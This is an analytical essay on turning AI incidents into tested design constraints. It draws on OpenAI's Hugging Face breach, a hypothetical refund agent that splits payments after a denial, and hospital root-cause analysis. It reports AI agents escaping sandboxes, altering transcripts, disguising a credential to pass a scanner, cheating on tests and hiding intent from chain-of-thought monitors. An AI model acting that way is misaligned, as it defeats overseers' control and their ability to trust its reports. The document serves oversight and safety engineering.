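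The accounts of the agents' motive overlap more than the table suggests. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so they could have submitted the answers for full marks. OpenAI describes this mistake too, but still presents the search for solutions as a primary motive. The difference affects the choice of fix, because hiding the published solutions wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the answers.

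The altered transcripts showed one command while the agent's software ran another. The two claims may be compatible if OpenAI's logs accurately recorded false outputs, but neither side explains the discrepancy. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious tests of this kind of alteration and couldn't rule out subtler uses. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records from machines that the agent couldn't reach.

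The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. No model can properly solve an impossible task, so the share of impossible tasks shouldn't exceed the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, but the higher estimate does. Either that estimate is wrong, or models had earlier found some correct answers by a forbidden route, which OpenAI's grader would have accepted. If the second explanation is right, some of OpenAI's past scores on this test were too high.

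The outside investigation has its own weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents they were studying. Sol made errors they didn't catch for some time, and they suspect its summaries were too charitable to the agents. They couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say that, except where noted, the removals weren't important to their conclusions.

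### Whether OpenAI's report is too shallow

Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* of a "distinct lack of new details or deep reflection". He thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. He also points out that its technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of the employees' reasoning.

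OpenAI's account leaves out the employees' reasoning, which is the more damaging gap. OpenAI reconstructs what the agents did almost to the minute, but it gives the decision of 27 June a single sentence. It doesn't say what the on-call staff knew, whom they told or why continuing seemed reasonable. It also doesn't explain what the team in late May did with its observation. An analysis using Leveson's CAST method would start with these questions, since these were the people in a position to stop the agents. OpenAI is also inconsistent about how much the warnings mattered. In the technical report, it writes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post of the same day it writes that they "should have".

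Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company that built the model chose the investigators, decided what they could see and will decide what to do about their findings. They quote Cotra, one of the investigators, who argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that the report leaves open which standards and governance structures the industry should adopt, though that is a lot to ask of one company's incident review.

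OpenAI has a reasonable defence. It published its findings five weeks after it disclosed its role, and it included the 27 June decision, which outsiders could hardly have discovered themselves. It says that the report covers technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so a fuller account may follow. It also gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues call an excellent precedent. Even Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for involving them.

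Haldar argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the breach was more a problem of systems than of the models' goals, and he would rather read a dry, factual review than a dramatic story about agent civilisations. He is right that better isolation could have contained these agents whatever they had learned in training. But according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents' quick return after the July rebuild supports that view.

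Willison says a company that trains a model on thousands of tasks at once could easily overlook a few agents leaving notes in a package server, which "explains (but does not excuse)" the weak monitoring. That explanation is fair for mid-May, when nobody is known to have noticed the notes, but it doesn't cover late May or 27 June, when employees had seen the behaviour and the work continued. Without an account of those two decisions to continue, outsiders can't judge whether the new escalation rules would have changed either of them.

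## Turning findings into design constraints

The changes OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face breach differ greatly in how much they depend on people. A cluster with no route to the internet stays isolated even when staff are busy or forget the reason for it, while an escalation rule works only if the person on call remembers and follows it. Hospitals have ranked corrective actions on this basis for more than twenty years.

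### The action hierarchy

*RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide to investigating harm to patients, ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people to remember to do a task correctly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs drew up this ranking, called the *action hierarchy*, in 2001, based on a scheme that other industries had long used to protect workers.

| Strength | Kinds of action | Hospital example |
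|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Remove the hazard, force the safe path, simplify the process | Tubes that connect only to the right device |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, independent duplicate calculations | A checklist before the first incision |
| Weaker | Training, warnings, new written policies | A reminder to check drip sites every two hours |

Training ranks low because staff leave and memories fade. Retraining the nurse who made an error also does nothing to stop the next nurse from making it in the same circumstances. The Foundation still considers training and policies necessary in many cases, and accepts them as a stopgap until something stronger is ready, but it wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It defends the ranking by citing more than fifty years of use in safety-critical industries, which is respectable evidence, though not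 a measured comparison.

### The same ranking for an AI system

A repair to an AI agent is best judged by how much it relies on the model to choose well. The table applies this test to the refund shop. The ranking is a synthesis, and the shop's hours and days are invented.

| Action | In the refund shop | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission | Take the refund tool away from the agent | Employees handle 2,000 refunds a month at five minutes each, about 167 hours | Another tool has the same effect |
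| Enforce the limit in code | The payment service refuses a refund that would bring an order's total to $500 without approval | A few days of engineering, then upkeep; some customers wait | The code checks the wrong quantity, as the per-call limit did |
| Change the training | The provider trains the model to stop and ask after a denial | A training run and a new round of tests, which only the provider can do | The behaviour becomes rarer but remains possible |
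| Add a monitor | A second model reads each session and can pause it | Computing power, reviewers' time and false alarms | It misses a case or reacts too late |
| Edit the prompt | Add "Never split a refund after a denial" | A few minutes | The model ignores the line, or the line changes other answers |

Training a model should rank higher than a training course for nurses, because a change to the model reaches every copy at once and doesn't fade overnight. However, the next version may lose the change, much as a hospital loses knowledge when nurses leave. Whether training should rank above monitoring is debatable, because a monitor that can block an action may do more good than training that only makes the action less likely.

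Monitoring is also expensive at scale. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, although this varies a lot between workloads. A shop that spends $1,000 a month on its model would hardly notice another $200. The hospital ranking places two nurses calculating a dose independently above one nurse checking another's calculation, which suggests a way to get more from that spending. A monitor that reads only the agent's own account of a refund is like the nurse checking another's calculation, so it should also see the order and the shop's rules.

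A prompt edit can still prevent many overpayments. In the fault tree, the agent split the refund after 30% of denials, which led to 12 overpayments per 1,000 complaints. If the new line in the prompt reduced splitting to 10%, there would be four. The limit in code would prevent them all, and it would keep working after the shop changed models.

The shop could add the line to the prompt on the first day and enforce the limit a few weeks later. It should also give the agent a permitted action to take after a denial. If the payment service turns every refused refund into a request for an employee's approval, the agent has less reason to look for a way around the limit.

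### Writing a constraint that someone can test

A hurried review might end with "the agent should be more careful with refunds". Nobody can test that, because any refund could count as careful or careless, and nobody has to do anything about it by any particular date. The shop's earlier constraint on the order's total is much better. A complete record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
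| Requirement | The total refunded on one order, in money or vouchers, stays below $500 unless an employee has approved the larger amount |
| Reason | On 8 June, after a denial at $750, the agent made two refunds of $375 |
| Enforcement | The payment service adds up all earlier refunds and vouchers on the order before it pays |
| Owner | One named payments engineer, with authority to change the service by 1 July |
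| Test | Seven direct cases on every change; replays of varied conversations when the model, prompt, tools or help pages change |
| Release rule | No change goes live with a failed or missing result; only the manager can grant an exception, which lapses after seven days |
| Outcome measure | Each month, the number of orders in the accounts that break the limit; the target is zero |
| Retirement | The agent can no longer issue refunds or vouchers, or another control passes the same tests with this one switched off |

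The National Patient Safety Foundation insists on one owner for each action because a committee dilutes responsibility. It also distinguishes a *process measure*, which confirms that people carried out the action, from an *outcome measure*, which shows whether the action worked. If a hospital introduces new technology to improve hand hygiene, the process measure might be that staff use the gel in 95% of 100 patient encounters observed over a week, and the outcome measure might be a 20% fall in infections passed on by staff. The shop's direct tests are a process measure, while its monthly count, taken from the accounts, is an outcome measure and would also reveal an overpayment made by a route that nobody had tested.

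The Foundation says a senior manager should approve or reject each action and record the reason for any rejection. If the shop's manager decides that the limit isn't worth the engineering work, the record shows who accepted the risk.

*After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025) from ASHRM, a US association of healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final review meeting and an audit to confirm that staff kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months. The shop might change its model several times in that period, so it needs the release rule as well as scheduled checks.

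A release rule matters only if the company will hold back a product because of it. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

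Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible check, but it can miss a gradual decline. Ten versions could each be worse than the last by too little for any single comparison to show. The rule therefore also needs a fixed limit, like the ceiling on a rate alarm.

### From the incident to a regression test

A *regression test* is a test that engineers repeat after every change to check that an old failure hasn't returned. The shop's payment service needs these direct cases, each on a simulated order:

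| Case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One refund of $450 | Paid |
| One refund of $750 that an employee has approved | Paid |
| Two refunds of $375 on different orders | Both paid |
| Two refunds of $375 on one order | Second refused |
| A refund of $499, then one of $1, on one order | Second refused |
| A refund of $375 and a voucher for $375 on one order | Second refused |
| Two refunds of $375 on one order, sent at the same moment | At most one paid |

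The first three cases protect legitimate customers. Without them, a payment service that refused everything would pass. The last case catches a common programming error. If the service handles both requests at once, it may read a previous total of $0 for each and approve both. To prevent this, the service has to reserve the amount for the first request before it checks the second.

These cases test the code, so one run of each is enough, except for the last, which depends on timing. The shop should also test the agent. The new limit stops this overpayment, but an agent that works around denials may do the same with a different tool. An engineer can replay the original conversation with simulated tools and count how often the agent tries another route after a denial. The rarer the original failure was, the more clean replays the shop needs.

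The engineer should test the fix on more than the coffee-machine complaint. If the new line in the prompt read "Never split a $750 refund into two payments", the agent might behave perfectly in 100 replays of that complaint, yet respond to a denied $900 refund with three payments of $300. The tests should vary the amount, the product, the language, the length of the conversation and the agent's reason for paying, while keeping the denial and an easy way around it. A colleague should write some of these variations and keep them from whoever writes the fix. If the agent never splits a refund in the original conversation but does so in 14% of the unseen ones, the fix has not removed the underlying behaviour.

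Real conversations include variations that nobody would think to write. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes OpenAI's *deployment simulation*, in which researchers take a sample of real chats with an existing model and have a new model respond instead. In about 1 case in 400 on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The people in these chats were replying to the older model, so a simulation becomes less realistic as the new model departs from the original conversation.

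### How training can hide a failure

Developers will be tempted to train on a good regression test. If the test conversations, or close copies, enter the training data, the model can learn the right response to them without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The score then improves but no longer measures the problem, so the unseen variations are useful only if they stay out of training.

A model can also exploit the test itself. When METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the model broke the rules so often that the result depended mostly on how METR counted the rule-breaking attempts. The model's *time horizon* (the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time) was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. A regression test that records only whether the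 agent finished the task would pass an agent that broke the rules to finish it.

Training against a monitor is more dangerous because it can damage the main way to find the failure. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's chain of thought, the model earns the same reward by not cheating as by cheating without writing the plan down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

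In a hypothetical example, a model commits 100 violations in 10,000 sessions before training, and the monitor catches 80. After training, the model commits 60 and the monitor catches 12. The 85% fall in alerts can look like success, but violations have fallen by only 40%, and missed violations have risen from 20 to 48.

The developer can detect this only with a measure that training has never influenced, such as a second monitor reserved for testing. Choosing whichever of many candidate versions triggers the fewest alerts creates a milder form of the same pressure. The shop is in a better position because its accounts show what the agent paid, regardless of what the agent wrote.

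### The long-running model

The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's account of its limited internal use describes two main failures. In the first, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

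In the second failure, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It told the user and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI attributes the failures largely to the model's persistence. Earlier models gave up when they met a barrier, so tests designed around shorter tasks had not revealed the problem. The model was also worse at remembering its instructions in long sessions. OpenAI's controls checked individual actions, much as the shop's policy checked individual refunds.

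OpenAI didn't write its response as a single constraint, but the main one amounts to this:

> If a monitor detects that a session may be bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary, the session stops until the user has examined it.

OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what it was doing. These measures are useful, but they sit in the middle and lower parts of the hierarchy. Repairing the sandbox would be a stronger measure. OpenAI doesn't list such a repair, though it may have made one without saying so. The user who reviews a paused session can also let it continue, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission requests.

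The evidence for the new safeguards is encouraging but thin. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gave no counts, and it warned that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. OpenAI also reported that better results on tests built from the incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, and that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. However, its monitor could have missed a new kind of circumvention.

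The "low severity" rating may also be too lenient. In one of the missed cases, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. In another, it issued a command to end every process it could on one machine, but the command timed out. If severity were based on what would have happened had nothing stopped the model, at least the first case would count as a warning.

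The constraint was also narrow. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The agents were running in tests that OpenAI's monitors did not cover. A constraint therefore has to state where it applies, and someone has to check that it is applied there. In October, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported METR's estimate that only 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the production vulnerabilities that METR found, but METR has not verified this.

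### Rewards that read the chain of thought

OpenAI had a policy against grading models' chains of thought in training, because the models could learn to hide their intent. In May 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, some of the language models that graded the attempts could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

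SDPnoticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* lists the affected models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of the faster Instant and mini models. One faulty reward favoured attempts that were useful overall, another penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation, and a third penalised the model when a planted command had succeeded. None was meant to punish suspicious reasoning, but a grader with access to the reasoning may give an attempt a lower score for a worrying sentence, even without instructions to do so.

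The immediate cause was that chain-of-thought text reached the graders. The policy had not prevented this over several model generations, and OpenAI discovered it only after building an automatic detector and scanning earlier training runs. A written policy is one of the weaker actions in the hospital ranking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident.

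OpenAI corrected the rewards and expanded the detector, which searches the text entering the reward process for patterns that indicate a chain of thought. It wrote on X that prevention "has to be built into the process" (OpenAI, 2026) and promised faster detection and further safeguards. The detector now helps enforce the written rule, but it can miss reasoning in an unexpected format. Removing the reasoning before any grader receives the text would be a stronger constraint, because graders could then see it only if an engineer deliberately changed the process.

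OpenAI also offered evidence that the mistake had done little harm. Redwood Research reviewed it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, after seeing an early draft:

- Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores.
- A general score for how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
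- In separate experiments, various amounts of deliberate grading did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news had caused. The remaining worry is a rare but important change that would not affect an average. Suppose the faulty grader scored 1.5% of a model's attempts, and 0.1% of those mentioned a dangerous goal:

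> 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 attempts in a million

(The review gives a result ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error. It also applies the 1.5% to GPT-5.4 Thinking, while SDPnoticias gives less than 0.6% for that model and less than 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.) If the grader penalised only those attempts, the model might learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood's reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the models learned to suppress something of this kind. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the properties they measured, but a model's willingness to mention a rare bad intention may respond differently.

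The review also points out other ways reasoning can become less informative. A new model may learn from an older model's outputs, or training on the visible answers may affect the hidden reasoning. A ban on grading the reasoning prevents neither, so OpenAI also needs an outcome measure, such as a minimum monitorability score that every model must reach before release. Each release needs this check because OpenAI has already found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors when told to try. Outsiders can repeat some of the measurements, since OpenAI has published data and code for many of its monitorability tests.

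### The cost of accumulated constraints

Incidents can add design constraints but rarely remove them. OpenAI says that its new security requirements after the Hugging Face breach came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it acknowledged that its safety requirements slow the release of models. It considers this tradeoff worthwhile, which is reasonable for systems that have broken into another company, but the same requirements would make little sense for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

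False blocks accumulate too. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, the rate Anthropic measured for its coding-agent classifier, and an agent takes 50 actions in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

> 1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

With five such checks on every action, the chance rises to 63%, though the true figure would probably be lower because real checks often make the same mistakes. An interruption also wastes more time when an agent works unattended, because a session that stops at midnight may sit idle until its user returns in the morning. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It says this did not weaken them, but it gives no before-and-after rates of false blocks or misses.

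Constraints can also conflict. Penalising needless questions makes an agent more pleasant to use, but an agent that must not exceed the user's instructions has to ask more often. OpenAI penalised unnecessary confirmation requests in some GPT-5 models and later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not ask for permission. No published evidence connects the two, but a company that tests each rule separately would miss such a conflict.

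Rules are harder to deal with when everyone has forgotten the reason for them. An engineer who finds an unexplained $500 limit three years from now may leave it in place, even if the shop by then sells mostly $800 machines, or may delete it and bring back the old failure. The chatbot failures of 2025 involved similar mistakes. Anthropic removed a workaround that was still hiding an error, and xAI left retired instructions in Grok's code.

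The written reason and the retirement condition in the shop's record are meant to prevent both mistakes. A long period without a refusal does not by itself justify retirement, because the agent may start asking for large refunds again once the limit is gone. The owner should run the constraint's regression tests in a simulation of the current system with the constraint switched off. If another control still prevents the failure, the shop can delete the constraint.

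The National Patient Safety Foundation counts removing unnecessary steps among its stronger actions, so pruning can itself be a safety measure. Lines in a prompt are the obvious first candidates, since they take minutes to add and nobody has to maintain them. Once the payment service enforces the order's total, the shop may no longer need the sentence that forbids splitting refunds. Before deleting it, the shop should replay some denials without it, in case it also keeps the agent from trying other tools.

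## Checking that fixes hold and that failures become rarer

An engineer can check in minutes that the shop's payment service refuses a second $375 refund. Checking whether the agent still looks for ways around a denial takes thousands of replays. Learning whether investigating incidents has made the shop's failures rarer overall takes even longer. Even if every repair holds, new failures could appear as fast as the old ones disappear.

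### How many clean trials a fix needs

Suppose the shop adds a line to the prompt that tells the agent to ask an employee after a denial. The manager wants to claim that the agent now tries another route after fewer than 1 in 1,000 denials. By the 3/n rule, the engineer needs about 3,000 replayed denials without a failure to make that claim with 95% confidence, which would cost $150 at five cents per replay.

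A single failure doesn't have to end the test, but the engineer then needs more replays to support the same claim:

| Failures seen | Replays needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

The engineer should choose a row before starting, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad fix extra chances to pass. The test is also strict enough that an edit that reduces the rate to 1 in 2,000, comfortably meeting the manager's target, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 replays without a failure. An engineer in a hurry may therefore keep trying new edits until one passes. If ten edits each leave the rate at 1 in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, so an edit found this way needs a fresh set of replays.

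A clean replay counts as evidence that a fix holds only if the checker would have detected a failure. If an automatic grader detects 80% of workarounds, 3,000 clean replays support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 800, rather than 1 in 1,000.

The replays also have to resemble real traffic, which can change after the test. Suppose the agent works around 1 in 100 denials when customers write by email, but only 1 in 10,000 when they use the chat page. If 5% of the denials come from email, the overall rate is about 0.6 in 1,000 and the manager's claim is true. If the share from email grows to 30%, the rate rises to about 3 in 1,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. Switching to a new model also invalidates the claim, because the replays tested the old one. The test costs $150, so the shop can afford to repeat it whenever it changes models.

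### Releasing a fix in stages

Even a good set of replays misses some cases, so many companies use a *staged release*, in which a small share of users gets the new version before everyone else. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a day releases a fix that still fails once in 1,000 requests. The fix would fail 10,000 times on the first day if released to everyone, but 100 times if released to 1% of users. If the fix works, the 1% release provides 100,000 clean requests in a day, provided the company can check them all.

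Stages are much less useful to the refund shop because it handles only 2,000 refunds a month. A 1% stage would contain 20 refunds a month, and even full traffic would take six weeks to produce 3,000. Stages would limit the shop's losses, but it would have to rely on replays to verify the fix.

A stage also has to last long enough to include unusual kinds of use. A half-hour trial could not have revealed the idle-session bug in Anthropic's coding agent. Engineers should compare the new and old versions over the same hours and count the failure that the fix addresses. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update did not measure flattery.

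After full release, the shop should keep sampling. If an employee reads 500 randomly chosen denials a month and finds no workarounds, the sample reaches 3,000 after six months. But if the shop changed its model at the end of the third month, only the last 1,500 apply to the current agent, and they support a claim that workarounds follow at most 1 in 500 denials. The limit on refunds needs no sampling, because the monthly check of the accounts covers every order.

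When an old cause produces another failure, the shop opens a new incident, as its triage rule requires. It should also reopen the old incident and mark its fix as failed, so that someone asks why the tests passed. The shop has to match incidents by cause, not symptom. If the limit ignored vouchers, a $750 overpayment split between a refund and a voucher would have the same cause as the original incident. A $750 overpayment that resulted from a mistyped product price would have a different cause.

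### Measuring the practice as a whole

A company can easily calculate how quickly it detects incidents, how many corrective actions it completes, how many of those are strong, and how often incidents repeat. But a change in any of these measures can be misleading about whether the system is safer.

The average *time to detection* covers only detected failures. Suppose a company finds ten incidents in a quarter, each after two days, and then searches its old transcripts and finds an eleventh that is 100 days old. The average jumps from 2 days to almost 11, although the company has become better at finding failures. Anthropic's discovery in July 2026 of an incident from April would have raised its average in the same way. The median in the hypothetical case would stay at two days, but reporting only the median would hide the 100-day delay.

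The *share of actions completed* is most informative when it is low, since an action that nobody carries out can't help. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of the actions that follow from their investigations. A high share is less informative because it counts all actions equally. If a team planned three reminders and a limit in code, it has completed 75% of its actions once it has sent the reminders, even if it hasn't built the limit.

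Counting the *share of strong actions* partly corrects for this, but people disagree about which actions are strong. In *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020), the two main reviewers graded hospital recommendations using the action hierarchy. Their agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These reviewers were outside the teams that wrote the recommendations, and a team that grades its own actions also has a reason to be generous. A strong action can also address the wrong cause. OpenAI's rebuild of its package service in July 2026 added technical barriers, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

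The *repeat rate* comes closest to measuring what a company wants to know, but most companies have too few incidents to use it. A fall from 4 repeats in 20 incidents last year to 2 in 20 this year could easily be chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, six repeats would still split 4 to 2, or more unevenly, about two-thirds of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20% to 10%, the company would need about 200 incidents in each period. At 20 incidents a year, that means ten years of data before the change and ten after. The rate also depends on how the team judges whether two incidents share a cause, and a team under pressure to reduce repeats can call the second one new.

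A more dependable measure is the rate of one kind of violation per opportunity, counted without relying on reports. The shop can calculate this for unapproved refunds from its accounts. Even then, the rate may fall for other reasons. Companies tend to adopt incident reviews after a bad year, and an average year usually follows a bad one whatever anyone does. A large company could account for this by introducing reviews in randomly chosen teams first and comparing them with the rest.

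### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades, with discouraging results. Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. None of these measures would have kept a second lens out of the room, and a year later a different surgeon chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

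Larger studies suggest such responses are typical. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, sorted the recommendations made at one American hospital. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, combined results from 11 studies.

| Study | Investigations | Recommendations | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
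| Kellogg and colleagues | 302 at one hospital, 2001–2008 | 499, from 106 of the investigations | 20% training, 19.6% process changes, 15.2% reminders of existing policy |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes, 2016–2018 | 760 | 2% strong, 15% medium, 82% weak |
| Lea and colleagues | 2,818 in 171 hospitals | 4,579 | 4.9% strong |

Kellogg and colleagues' abstract gives 731 recommendations, but the paper's average of 4.7 per investigation is consistent with a total of 499. The three rows aren't independent, because Lea and colleagues' review includes the other two studies.

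Weak recommendations don't prove that the investigations failed. Kwok and colleagues did not measure outcomes. Kellogg and colleagues found that surgeons kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital investigated every case. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the investigations. Lea and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed didn't report recurrence comprehensively. Peerally and Dixon-Woods write in *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* that it remains unclear whether the method improves patient safety.

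Some individual studies, however, have reported safer care after root-cause analyses. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* describes the United Kingdom's successful programme against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The programme required a root-cause analysis for every bloodstream infection that a patient acquired in hospital. Infections were easy to track because a laboratory test identifies each case and hospitals can count cases every month. But the analyses were only one part of the programme, so we can't tell from the result how much they contributed. When another hospital tried to copy the requirement in 2010, the analyses took place only after its infection-control team took over responsibility for them from the clinical staff.

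Poor execution may explain part of the hospitals' record. In Hong Kong, the hospital authority had last run central training in root-cause analysis in 2009, and most members of the investigating panels had no formal training. None of the 11 studies in Lea and colleagues' review reported a specific method for getting from causes to recommendations. Even a long inquiry can lead only to a reminder to staff. In the four studies that recorded the time, investigators spent between 3 and 90 hours on a case.

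AI companies have a large advantage over hospitals because engineers can have an agent repeat roughly the same task 3,000 times to see whether a fix works, which surgeons can't do with an operation. Engineers can also enforce a limit in code. But AI companies are just as tempted to choose an easy fix, such as adding a sentence to a prompt, which takes even less work than putting up a poster in a hospital.

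Peerally and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", in which equipment makers and other suppliers contribute to a hazard but the hospital has no power over them. The refund shop is in much the same position with the company that trains its model. Peerally and colleagues also warn that studying incidents one at a time hides patterns across them, and recommend analysing incidents in groups. The shop might review a year of incidents together to see how many involved a limit that the software applied to each call separately.

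A hospital can also measure how much work its investigators do. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) studied 20 review committees in a French hospital over one year. The committees reviewed 1,707 adverse events, analysed 91 of them in depth and decided on 206 corrective actions. They evidently worked hard and chose their cases selectively, but we can't tell from these counts whether patients were safer.

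### What aviation's reports can show

Aviation is the usual model for learning from near misses. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names. The US aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

Such reports are good evidence that a hazard exists. If several crews describe mistaking the same taxiway for a runway, the airport has something to fix, and a single detailed report may show how the mistake happens. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often the hazard occurs.

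Suppose crews have 1,000 near misses in a year and report 10% of them. An awareness campaign then raises the reporting rate to 40%, while better markings halve the number of near misses to 500. Reports still double, from 100 to 200. A company that encourages its engineers to report odd behaviour by agents should likewise expect its incident count to rise. If a manager treats that rise as failure, engineers will soon report less.

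Commercial flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved in the same period, so we can't tell from the accident record how much confidential reporting contributed. Peerally and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries use expert accident investigators, while hospitals mostly rely on local teams. Copying aviation's forms may not achieve much without expert investigators like aviation's.

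### Evidence from AI companies

None of the accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI described earlier compares the rate of serious failures before and after the company began to treat violations as incidents. The accounts do offer some evidence about individual fixes, such as OpenAI's replays of its long-running model. Anthropic's two long episodes of degraded quality, in 2025 and 2026, are a reason to doubt the wider practice, but two episodes can't establish a trend.

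Raw incident totals don't show whether failures are becoming rarer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number could reflect worse behaviour, more agents, better monitoring or a broader definition of an incident. The same article reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. This figure is more useful because it has a denominator and Anthropic could run the same test on its next model. A lower rate would still need checking, in case the new model had simply learned the test.

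### Whether learning from failures comes too late

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, objects to the whole approach. He explained his resignation from the company in The Atlantic in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he criticised OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerge. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable.

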